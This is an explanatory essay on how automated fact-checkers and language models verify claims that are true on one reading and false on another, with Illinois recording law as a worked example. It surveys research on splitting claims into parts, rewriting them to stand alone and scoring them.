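# How AI systems should verify claims that are true on one reading and false on another

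## How a claim can be true on one reading and false on another

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a claim is true. Large language models now do much of this work, both in dedicated fact-checking systems and in research assistants that people ask to confirm something they have read. Either kind of system must determine what a claim asserts before comparing it with evidence, but ordinary sentences often don't make that clear. A reading is one of the propositions that a person can reasonably take a sentence to express, and some sentences have one reading that is true and another that is false.

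The claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" can be read in three ways, according to *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė et al., 2023), which includes it in a dataset of claims derived from people's search queries. It is true of recording without the consent of all parties, false of recording with their consent, and undecided if nobody knows whether they consented. The claim is underspecified, meaning that it omits a detail its truth depends on.

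The law is more specific than that. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *720 ILCS 5/14-2*, a person commits eavesdropping by knowingly and intentionally using a device, "in a surreptitious manner", to record a private conversation without consent. A participant needs the consent of all the other parties, and an outsider needs the consent of everyone. *720 ILCS 5/14-1* defines "surreptitious" as by stealth, deception, secrecy or concealment, and counts a conversation as private if at least one party intended it to be, in circumstances that reasonably justified the expectation. So a person who openly records a meeting with a phone on the table does not commit this offence, even without consent, and neither does a person who secretly records a shouting match in the street. Members of the public may also record police officers on duty in public places. *720 ILCS 5/14-3* exempts, among others,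 people who record a conversation they are part of because they reasonably suspect another party of a crime against them or their household, and have reason to believe the recording may capture evidence of it.

"Illegal without consent" was a better summary before 2014. From 1994, the statute covered any conversation, private or not. In March 2014, the Illinois Supreme Court struck it down in *People v. Clark* because it made it a felony to record, for example, a political debate in a park. Illinois then had no eavesdropping statute for nine months, according to the Illinois State Bar Association (2015), until the governor signed the present one in December. A web page from 2012 and one from 2015 can therefore contradict each other on this claim and both be correct.

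### Where different readings come from

The simplest reason a claim can have more than one reading is that a word in it has several senses. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "John and Anna are married", which may mean that they are married to each other or that each has a spouse.

Sentence structure can also make a claim ambiguous, even when none of its words are. "More interesting seminars" can mean additional interesting seminars or seminars that are more interesting. *Trification* (Barik, Shou and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim that its own fact-checking system misread. The claim was that the series "where Julianna Margulies had the role" of the nurse Carol Hathaway had a total of 331 episodes. The system interpreted this to mean that Margulies appeared in all 331, but the quoted phrase means only that she played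 the part in that series.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity in the strict sense, where a term has several discrete meanings, from vagueness, where a term has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. The distinction can be hard to apply to real examples. Glockner and colleagues list "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" under vagueness, but "can" might mean "are able to" or "are legally allowed to", which looks more like ambiguity.

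Many claims leave out a condition, such as a time, a place or a population. "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", a claim from one dataset, is false in Britain, where no licence is needed, but it can't be settled without specifying a place. Questions can leave out conditions too. The title question of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) gives neither a country nor a season.

Words such as "all" and "most" usually have an unstated limit. An advertisement's claim that most dentists recommend a toothpaste may refer to dentists in general or only to those who answered the manufacturer's survey.

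Lastly, a claim can carry an implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. "Some of the patients recovered" suggests that others did not. If they all did, the statement is literally true but the suggestion is false. Evidence can carry implicatures too. In an example from Glockner and colleagues, the claim is that red-eared sliders, a kind of turtle, can live in the ocean, and the evidence is a passage about them wintering at the bottom of ponds and shallow lakes. Four of six annotators took that as refuting the claim, although the passage does not mention the ocean.

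The Illinois sentence combines several of these. It leaves out conditions about consent and secrecy, whether it is true has changed over time, and "a conversation" might cover every conversation or only private ones.

### Narrow and broad scope

The scope of a claim is the range of people, places, times, conditions and degrees it covers. A broader reading covers more cases and so asserts more. Here are three readings of the Illinois claim, from narrowest to broadest, and whether each is true under the state's eavesdropping law at three dates, leaving the exemptions aside.

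| Reading | 2010 | Mid-2014 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: It is illegal to record a private conversation secretly and without the consent of all parties | true | false | true |
| r2: It is illegal to record any conversation without the consent of all parties | true | false | false |
| r3: It is illegal to record any conversation, even if all parties consent | false | false | false |

A claim that every case of some kind is illegal may be read as covering a broad set of cases or a smaller set inside it. If every case in the broad set is illegal, then every case in the smaller set is too. So if the two readings differ in truth on a given date, the narrow one must be true.

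Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Not every secret recording of a private conversation is illegal" covers fewer cases than "Not every recording is illegal", but it is the stronger claim because it entails the second. (Both are true today because of the exemption for people who suspect a crime.) A checker that always picks the reading with the fewest cases, in order to be cautious, will therefore pick the stronger claim when the sentence begins with "not every". "Some" also reverses the direction. "Most" gives no entailment either way, since most dentists might recommend a toothpaste even if most of those in the survey did not. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes systems built on natural logic, which works out such entailments from the wording of a sentence without translating it into formulas.

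A negation alone can also create a second reading. "The novel has not been banned in many schools" may mean that many schools have not banned it, or that few have. Liu and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers whether the sentence contradicted a statement that many schools had banned the book. Five said it did and four said it did not. When the researchers spelled out each reading, all nine agreed on whether it contradicted the statement.

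A claim has readings r1, r2, …, rn. Each reading ri has a plausibility pi, the probability that a reader in the context would take the claim that way, and a truth value vi, which is 1 if the reading is true, 0 if it is false, and unknown if the evidence does not settle it. If the list is complete, the plausibilities add to 1, and the sum of pi × vi is the probability that a reader takes the claim to mean something true. Suppose that 60% of readers take the Illinois claim as r1, 30% as r2 and 10% as r3. The sum is then 0.6 today, and it would have been 0.9 under the law of 2010.

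The list of readings stays short because it includes only plausible ones. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of one collection of parsed sentences in which 5% had at least 650,000 possible meanings, counting every way of ordering words like "every" and "some". Hardly any of those meanings would occur to a reader.

### Where a pipeline fixes the reading

Kekatos and colleagues describe professional fact-checking in nine stages: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. In the "construct" stage, the checker decides what a remark means by turning it into a checkable claim with a definite scope. The published article then lets readers see which reading the checker judged. Kekatos and colleagues find the "construct" stage largely absent from automated systems. A typical automated pipeline detects claims, splits them up, rewrites them to stand alone,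 retrieves evidence and issues a verdict. One of these steps still determines the reading, but as a side effect.

Claim detection means deciding which sentences state something that can and should be checked. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does this with a prompt that rejects ambiguous references, such as "the war" when it's unclear which war is meant. But an ambiguous or subjective term can count as specific if it implies "a measurable tendency". The Illinois claim would probably pass because its references are clear, even though it leaves out a condition. The pipeline would then treat it as having one meaning.

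Decomposition splits a text into atomic claims, each meant to state a single fact. A tenant might write, "My landlord secretly taped our phone call. It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation." The first sentence suggests that the second means r1, but on its own the second could as easily mean r2 or r3. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) require each claim to keep its meaning in context, but they allow context only for resolving references such as pronouns and acronyms. "Secretly" is not a reference, so it might well be lost. When a sentence mixes a specific fact with generic language, the same rules keep only the specific fact, which can discard the broad claim the writer cared about.

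Decontextualisation, which rewrites a sentence so that it keeps its meaning when read alone, only partly solves this problem. Kekatos and colleagues point out that it resolves references but does not specify the quantifier, time interval, population or measure. Some systems go further, such as Barik and colleagues', which uses search results to replace a phrase like "these actions" with the names of particular court cases. Later steps then work from the new wording. Removing the replacement step lowered the system's macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the labels, from 70.6 to 66.3. But if the new wording reflects the wrong reading, the mistake carries over into the later steps.

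Retrieval affects which readings people notice. Glockner and colleagues remark that the Illinois claim seems clear until one compares it with the evidence, and their analysis supports this. They identify the missing detail as consent in their preprint and as secrecy in the version they published in 2024. None of the annotators judged secret recording prominent enough to make the claim true overall. A search that found only a page from 2012 would support r2, while one that found advice on filming the police would refute it.

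The reading of a claim can change even at the verdict step. In *Fact-check?* (2026), the search engine Perplexity gives each social-media post a verdict in two fields. In the main field, loose wording or missing context does not make a post false "so long as the main assertion holds". The other field applies a stricter reading and allows "mixed" for a post with a correct core but misleading framing. The same post can therefore be true in one field and mixed in the other. For the Illinois claim, a model would first have to decide whether the consent rule is missing context or part of the main assertion, which the prompt does not specify.

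More rigorous reasoning later in the process does not resolve the ambiguity. Some systems translate a claim into a logical formula and prove or refute it, but the proof applies only to the formula, not to the original sentence. Kekatos and colleagues call the result of a bad translation a "confidently wrong certificate".

A system makes a silent choice when it answers on one reading without telling the user that another was possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related pattern, ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. They do not object to every case, since a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful.

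### Six policies

A system that has noticed more than one reading could follow any of these policies:

- Check the words: judge what the sentence states as worded, and leave aside what the speaker probably meant.
- Check the intended meaning: use the context to work out which reading the speaker had in mind, and judge that one.
- Check the most defensible reading: apply the principle of charity, the norm of interpreting speakers so that what they say is reasonable or defensible, and judge the claim in that form.
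- Check what the audience will believe: judge the proposition that readers are likely to take away, whatever the speaker meant.
- Report every reading: list the plausible readings and give a verdict on each.
- Ask or decline: ask the user which reading they mean, or withhold the verdict.

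## Checking each statement as it is worded

The main attraction of the literal policy, which checks only the words, is that nobody has to guess the speaker's intentions, for which there is usually little evidence. Two checkers who disagree can argue about the same words. The policy also holds speakers to what they said. If a politician announces that every school in a district has reopened when a fifth are still shut, the statement is false, and explaining later that "every" meant "nearly every" doesn't make it true.

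American perjury law takes the same approach, and the leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath in his company's bankruptcy proceedings when a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he didn't mention that he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The statute punished witnesses for stating what they did not believe, and Bronston's answer was true. The Court did not want juries to guess whether a witness meant a true answer to mislead. If an answer dodges the question, the lawyer should notice and ask again.

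That remedy is less useful to a fact-checker, because someone who reads a claim online usually can't ask its writer a follow-up question. The Court also conceded that in casual conversation a listener might well take Bronston's answer as a denial, and many claims that people want checked are closer to casual conversation than to testimony.

The Court also did not equate literal meaning with the least that the words could logically mean. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times, answers five. Anyone who has entered fifty times has also entered five times, but the Court doubted that such an answer would be even technically true. So a literal checker still has to work out what the words state, and may need some context to do it.

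### Splitting a text into single facts

Software that checks wording usually splits the text into separate claims first. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about financial documents, explains that an unsupported figure can otherwise go unnoticed in a well-supported account. The system produces between one and eight claims, then gathers evidence for each and audits each independently. Splitting the text doesn't commit a checker to the literal policy, but judging each claim alone removes most of the context and leaves the checker with little more than the wording.

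*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact that describes either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. Such a claim must lose meaning if divided, contain enough information to avoid any ambiguity with the original, be worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. The definition suits biographies better than laws, since a rule about all recordings is not a fact about any individual.

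Their annotators worked through 500 long answers in Chinese in three steps:

1. They divided each answer into sentences.
2. They sorted the sentences into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and kept only the facts. In an answer about Stephen Hawking, for example, "He is the greatest scientist in my mind" needs no checking.
3. They split each factual sentence into atomic claims, using the question and the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with names.

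Of 2,907 sentences, 2,484 were kept as factual, and these yielded 4,956 claims, about two per sentence. A verifier would then compare each claim with evidence, and a last step would combine the results.

The best-known way of combining them comes from *FActScore* (2023), which scores a text by the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

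Here y is the text, A is the set of atomic claims in it, and C is the source, such as Wikipedia. A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it answers.

FActScore measures precision, the share of a text's statements that are right, and does not count what the text leaves out. Suppose Dana recorded a phone call with a landlord, who had agreed to the recording. Someone posts: "Dana recorded a call with the landlord. The call lasted twenty minutes. In Illinois it is a crime to record a private conversation secretly and without everyone's consent." If the source confirms all three statements, the post scores 3/3 = 1, although most readers would conclude that Dana committed a crime. A second post says that Dana recorded the call, that the landlord had agreed, that secret recording without consent is a crime, and that the call took place on 3 March, when it was really 4 March. This post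 scores 3/4 = 0.75, so the misleading post scores higher than the honest one with a wrong date.

The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims. A text with one true claim and one false claim scores 0.5. If the splitter adds two trivial truths, such as the fact that the person exists, the score rises to 0.75.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The Illinois claim breaks the first assumption, because whether a statute supports it depends on the reading. A source with web pages from both 2012 and 2015 would break the third.

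*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks AI systems' answers to veterinary questions and weights each claim by the harm it could do if it were wrong, instead of weighting all claims equally. An unsupported drug dose therefore lowers the score more than an unsupported study date. In the example above, though, no choice of weights would lower the misleading post's score, because the source supports every claim in the post.

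### Designs that keep to the wording

A language model asked to extract claims may quietly correct them. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) therefore instruct their extractor to take each claim exactly as written, even if it seems implausible or contradictory, and not to "fix, rephrase, or interpret" it. The same prompt asks for standalone sentences, which conflicts with this instruction whenever a sentence contains a pronoun. The researchers report that pronouns cut off from what they refer to are the main weakness of their pipeline.

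Their system, HallDetect, checks whether an answer is faithful to a source document. It divides the document into passages of several sizes, and a small classifier estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim:

Score(claim) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two maximums can come from different passages. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole answer fails. Otherwise, the answer passes only if the geometric mean of the scores is above 0.5.

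A claim with one true reading and one false reading would get a low score under this rule. Suppose the source describes Illinois law in full. One passage, on secret recording, supports the Illinois claim with a probability of 0.85. Another, on recording with consent, contradicts it with a probability of 0.80. The score is 0.05, and the answer fails. The answer would also fail if the claim were absent from the source, since both probabilities would be low. A reviewer would need the list of passages to tell the two cases apart, because the score would be low in both.

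*SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures. The system treats "all", "every", "only", "highest" and "same" as hard qualifiers, because a single counterexample can make a claim that uses them false. It judges softer terms like "usually" and "slightly" by the main trend in the data. It also separates the central parts of a claim from background, such as a proposed explanation for a result, and calls the claim supported only if the evidence entails every central part. Under these rules, a claim that says "all" is checked literally, as the literal policy requires. The rules are less help with the Illinois claim, which contains none of the listed words and is disputed because people disagree about whether "a conversation" means every conversation.

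Formal logic is stricter still, since it makes a checker write the scope down. Let R(x) mean that x is a recording of a conversation in Illinois, and let I(x) mean that x is illegal. The broadest reading of the claim is then:

∀x (R(x) → I(x))

In words, every recording is illegal. The narrowest reading adds three conditions, that the conversation is private, P(x), that the recording is secret, S(x), and that not everyone consents, ¬C(x):

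∀x ((R(x) ∧ P(x) ∧ S(x) ∧ ¬C(x)) → I(x))

A solver can refute the first formula with one example of a legal recording. It can derive the second from the statute, if we ignore the exemptions. Both results are sound, so the verdict depends on which formula is chosen.

Logic-based checking works best when a claim's wording leaves little room for interpretation. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which translates financial claims into arithmetic and checks them against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. They also describe ProoFVer, which changes a claim step by step into its evidence and labels the logical relation at each step. It computes the verdict from those labels alone, so the proof it displays is the actual reason for the verdict. On examples with altered facts, ProoFVer beat the next best model by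 13.2 points. Neither result shows that a system can choose the right formula for a sentence like the Illinois one, and a claim that passes such a proof can still mislead readers.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of splitting claims, in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The researchers then asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, whether each original rumour was true or false, and varied what else they gave it.

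Without splitting, the model's macro-F1 was 0.564. The table gives its macro-F1 with the parts included.

| Verdicts supplied on the parts | All articles repeated for each part | Only the relevant sentences for each part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by the same model | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Correct, from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |

The one clear gain over the unsplit rumour, of about 0.06, came when people had both chosen the evidence for each part and supplied the correct verdicts on the parts. No working fact-checker has that much help. When the annotators' verdicts were missing, the chosen evidence alone left the model slightly worse off than if nobody had split the rumour at all. With predicted verdicts, the result depended heavily on the evidence. (The middle row seems to come from a smaller test set, so it compares only roughly with the others.)

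Akhter and colleagues also tried splitting on two other datasets, without verdicts or separate evidence for the parts. Macro-F1 fell by about 0.07 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources per claim, and barely changed on a set of claims about COVID-19. They conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. They add that a part-checker should label parts "unverified" more often, so that it passes on fewer mistakes. Their evidence for this second point is thinner. With separate evidence, macro-F1 was 0.584 using a part-checker that abstained on 35% of parts and 0.596 using one that abstained on 16%, and both results varied a good deal between runs.

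Two of the designs above did better than checkers that didn't split. HallDetect caught between 96% and 100% of unfaithful news summaries, compared with 52% when the same classifier was applied to each summary as a whole. But it also raised more false alarms, and precision, the share of flagged summaries that were unfaithful, fell from 0.83 to around 0.6. Wang and colleagues report that macro-F1 rose from 76.0 to 79.2 with the larger of their two models. They also report that the share of claims judged correctly against both the original evidence and an altered version rose from 54.8% to 63.1%.

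Neither comparison isolates the effect of splitting, however. HallDetect splits the source into passages as well as the answer into claims, and Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. SciLens adds several rounds of inspection and, where available, text versions of the tables.

Kartáč and colleagues found a larger advantage for judging the parts separately. A model that did this gave whole answers scores that correlated at up to 0.77 with scores based on veterinary experts' judgements, compared with below 0.5 when a model scored each answer in one go. But the experts had judged only the same parts, and the researchers calculated their whole-answer scores with the same formula, which favoured the method that used those parts.

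Splitting claims down to single facts, as FActScore does, is not always best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measure a claim's size by the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a single fact scores 0 and four facts score 2. They found that the best size depends on the verifier. When retrieving evidence, one version of Llama 3 was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for the task was most confident about claims with four.

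They then trained a splitter to stop at the piece size where the verifier was most confident. Compared with existing methods, it raised confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy by 0.12. The accuracy gain came from text written by Perplexity. Confidence also rose on text written by ChatGPT, but accuracy on claims with four facts was lower than with any of the four other splitters, whichever way the verifier worked. A splitter can evidently make a verifier more confident without making its verdicts more accurate. All three verifiers were small by current standards, so the best piece sizes may have changed since.

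Splitting should at least make verdicts easier to reproduce, and agreement between human annotators gives some idea of how much. Akhter and colleagues had annotators label the same 300 parts and measured agreement of 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The veterinary experts reached 0.62 on a comparable scale. They were allowed to count a claim as supported if it could "be reasonably inferred" from the source, which leaves more room for judgement.

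### How a split changes what a sentence asserts

A checker can safely judge the two parts of "A and B" separately, because the sentence is true exactly when both parts are true. Many other sentences can't be split safely. "A if C" asserts A only in some cases, so splitting it into "A" and a separate remark about C produces a broader claim, which can be false even though the original is true. Splitting "A because B" can let a false sentence pass, since A and B can both be true when B is not the reason for A.

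*CREDENCE* (2026) prompts the model to make this second kind of split, turning "A because B" into "A" and "B". Split this way, the sentence "The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the recording law because mobile phones had become common" passes, since the court did strike down the law and phones had become common. But the sentence is false, because the court's reason was that the law covered too many conversations. The prompt does tell the model to keep reporting verbs, such as "claimed" and "denied", so that a report of what someone intends doesn't turn into a statement that it happened.

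Kartáč and colleagues inspected 120 passages, most about a sentence long, that a model had split into claims, and found problems in 11. In five of these, the meaning had changed. One passage said that the combination of old age and a brain lesion signifies a higher risk of early death, and the model added claims that old age and a lesion each signify a higher risk. Another said there was limited evidence for using low-dose ketamine for abdominal pain in horses, and the model extracted the claim that vets use it for that.

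Five in 120 is about 4%, although with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The count may also be too low. One passage recommended continuous or prolonged infusion of certain antibiotics for dogs with sepsis "when pharmacodynamic targets are difficult to achieve" with intermittent doses. Splitting the passage into claims produced an unconditional recommendation of continuous infusion for dogs with sepsis, another of prolonged infusion, and a separate claim about when the recommendation applies. The researchers listed this passage as faulty because two of its other claims were uninformative, but they did not count separating the condition from the recommendations as a change of meaning.

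Errors introduced by splitting may matter little for a model's average score, but they can matter to someone relying on a single answer. When Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 faulty splits by hand, the scores of those passages changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average change over all 120 passages was 0.006. However, one passage fell from 1.0 to 0.73. If splitting changes the meaning of 4% of passages, and the errors are independent, an answer with ten passages has about a one in three chance of containing at least one error. Under a rule like HallDetect's, the whole answer fails if even one part has become false.

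Another reply is that better ways of splitting claims can keep their conditions attached. *TriQua* (2026) represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with qualifiers for the time, place or conditions under which it holds. It leaves a phrase whole if dividing it would change its core meaning. The antibiotics claim would fail a test in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, which checks whether each part still has every qualifier it needs to be complete and accurate, such as a time, a condition or the name of whoever said it.

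These repairs are good, and the literal policy requires them, since a checker that drops "when" or "because" is no longer checking the sentence as worded. But none is guaranteed to work. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. The repairs can also protect only the qualifiers in the text. TriQua's instructions forbid adding information that the text doesn't state, which is right for a literal checker but leaves an omitted condition missing. Claimify, an extractor from Microsoft Research, goes beyond the literal policy by using context to resolve ambiguity before it extracts a claim.

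### The literal verdict on the Illinois claim

"It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" is already a single fact by most of these standards, so splitting would leave it unchanged, as would an extractor that copies statements. TriQua's format would record Illinois as the place, but it could not attach a consent condition because the sentence doesn't mention one.

The wording of the claim that it is illegal to record a conversation in Illinois doesn't quite settle its scope. If "a conversation" means "at least one conversation", the claim is true. But a statement that it is illegal to do something normally covers every case of doing it, and a literal checker would probably read it that way. On that reading the verdict is "refuted", because Illinois allows people to record a conversation when everyone consents. *Veri-R1* (2025), which describes a method of training models to verify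 claims, includes this claim in its discussion of flawed or ambiguous training data. It notes that recording is illegal only under specific conditions, so the claim is not correct for all conversations.

The verdict would have been the same in 2010, when recording any conversation without everyone's consent was a crime. Someone who saw only the word "refuted" and secretly recorded a phone call would have broken the law then, and in most cases would break it now. A checker following the literal policy would also refute the opposite claim, "It is legal in Illinois to record a conversation", because some recordings are illegal. The two verdicts are consistent, but a tenant who checked both claims would still not know whether they could legally record a particular conversation.

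## Checking what the speaker meant in context

A teacher who tells a colleague that "everyone passed" means everyone in the class. A checker that finds a student elsewhere who failed has refuted something the teacher never asserted. The main argument for checking the intended meaning is that people can use the same sentence to assert different propositions in different settings, and the setting usually makes clear which one the speaker meant.

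The rule is to pick the reading with the highest plausibility in the context and judge only that one:

verdict = vk, where pk is the largest of p1, …, pn

The policy is about what a speaker meant, whereas plausibility measures how readers would understand the sentence. Speakers' intentions can't be observed directly, but speakers generally choose words they expect others to understand, so readers' understanding is good evidence of what a speaker meant.

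### Making a sentence stand alone

Automated systems mostly apply this policy through decontextualisation. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined this as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can interpret it without any context, and so that it is true in the same circumstances as the original was in its context. Later work relies on this definition.

The definition of decontextualisation deliberately leaves out implicatures. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the reply is "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final." The rewritten reply has to name the team and the tournament, but it need not preserve the suggestion that Croatia has never won. Samuel Bronston's answer about his company's Zurich account would likewise still be true after rewriting. To check everything a speaker meant, a system has to do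 more than decontextualise the claim.

The definition of decontextualisation covers more than pronouns. In one of the researchers' examples, an annotator changes "all fights" to "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship", which limits "all" to the cases the writer had in mind. So the problem Kekatos and colleagues raise, that decontextualisation leaves quantifiers and populations unspecified, seems to come from how later systems apply the idea.

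Choi and colleagues assume that a sentence keeps its original time and place, so their rewriting leaves "thus far" as it is. A fact-checker can't assume that, because the rewriting would also leave "It is illegal", from a 2012 web page, unchanged, and the checker might then compare it with today's law.

Rewriting is also easier for some texts than others. Of 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in the training data, annotators left 31% unchanged, edited 60%, and judged that minor edits could not make the other 9% stand alone. The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because it assumes little about its readers. News and fiction were harder in a pilot study, and the researchers expected social-media posts to be difficult too because those depend on very specific social contexts. Many of the claims people want checked come from news and social media.

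### How much context to add

A claim needs enough context to be unambiguous, but each added detail is something else the checker has to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, evidence about another Ann Jansson can seem to confirm it. If it also gives her date of birth and her club, a source has to confirm those details too, and few sources mention them.

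"Molecular Facts" proposes a compromise called a molecular fact, which adds just enough detail to a claim to identify its meaning. Of the rewordings that identify the meaning correctly, the best is the one that the most documents fully support. For example, "rugby player" is a better description of a person than the name of a former club, because more documents will confirm it. This rule helps a checker choose the wording but not the reading, because it assumes that the checker already knows the intended meaning.

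To measure the harm from adding too much detail when rewriting claims, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and generated articles that supported most of the facts in an answer but omitted one. They then looked for claims that the article supported before rewriting but not after. They discarded cases where the extra detail was necessary, such as "In the US" before "all taxes must be paid by April 15". With those cases excluded, rewriting had added too much to 1.7% of claims with a restrictive prompt and to 9.6% with a looser one.

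A second experiment used 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. The researchers also judged by hand whether 25 of the rewritten claims had the right amount of context. The restrictive prompt in this experiment comes from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system.

| Rewriting method | Accuracy | Right amount | Too much | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | – | – | – |
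| Looser prompt | 76.2% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Restrictive prompt | 73.4% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

Any rewriting was better than none. The looser prompt was the most accurate even though it usually added too much, so unneeded detail did little harm in this test. The last three columns are rough because they cover only 25 claims. Every method was also poor at catching unsupported claims, with molecular facts doing best at 38.8%. The model was a 2024 version of GPT-4, so the rates are out of date, but the trade-off doesn't depend on the model.

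*TriQua* deals with the trade-off by keeping the context but scoring it separately. It splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into a core fact and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. These count as three units, so a wrong year lowers the score to 2/3 instead of 0. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores differed from human annotators' by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier methods had slightly larger errors with all five models tested.

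One of those methods, VeriScore, writes each claim as a full sentence. On a set of long answers about varied subjects, a judge model found that 98.0% of VeriScore's claims could stand alone, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's. But the original text supported only 97.0% of VeriScore's claims, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's, because VeriScore sometimes added information. A second judge model ranked the two methods the same way.

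Partial credit is awkward for judging what somebody meant. Take the claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation, even if everyone consents." TriQua would probably find a core fact, a place and a condition, and a verifier that rejected only the condition would give the claim 2/3. But the speaker asserted the whole sentence, and it is false. When *TriQua* gives short claims a single verdict, it counts a claim as unsupported if any part fails. Even so, checking these claims whole worked better than splitting them into parts, with F1 scores of 86.2 against 85.9 for the larger of two models and 87.6 against 83.5 for the smaller.

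### Stopping when readers would disagree

The methods above assume that context settles the meaning, but Claimify checks whether it does. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), who introduced Claimify in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, believe it was the first claim extractor to do so. They criticise molecular facts for forcing a choice of meaning, and for relying on the model's prior knowledge of people instead of on the text.

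Claimify takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and puts each sentence through three stages:

1. Selection: a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes what isn't. A neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses "mind blowing".
2. Disambiguation: the model looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one interpretation. It rewrites the sentence if the question and the preceding five sentences settle the meaning.
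3. Decomposition: the model splits the sentence into claims and puts context that it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

In the second stage, Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advancing "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably agree that each did one. If it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", readers would have no basis for choosing, so Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts are clear.

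The model predicts whether readers would agree, without consulting any actual readers. Claimify runs the prompt three times and continues if the model classifies the sentence as clear or resolvable in at least two runs. The brackets in the third stage are useful in a checker of intended meaning because they show users which parts of the reading the system supplied.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, containing 6,490 sentences, and used GPT-4o for every method they compared. The source text supported 99.0% of Claimify's claims, about the same as VeriScore's 99.2% and more than the 96.6% and 89.1% of two other extractors. Claimify was the most accurate at deciding which sentences contained a factual claim, at 91.8% compared with 81.6% for the runner-up. However, the researchers left out the sentences that Claimify had declined to interpret, so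 this figure doesn't account for any claims lost by declining.

Their test of context was more original. They argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker who doesn't know Smith was talking about electric vehicles might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. "The court" looks incomplete, but in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency, it could only mean the US Supreme Court. So the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the results.

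With Google as the search engine, Claimify had an acceptable result for 80.6% of claims, and the other three extractors had between 78.2% and 78.4%. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. When the researchers added the context that Claimify had left out, the verdict changed for 11.5% or 12.5% of its claims, depending on the search engine. Some of those changes may reflect the difficulty of finding evidence for a very detailed claim, but many claims still depended on the missing context.

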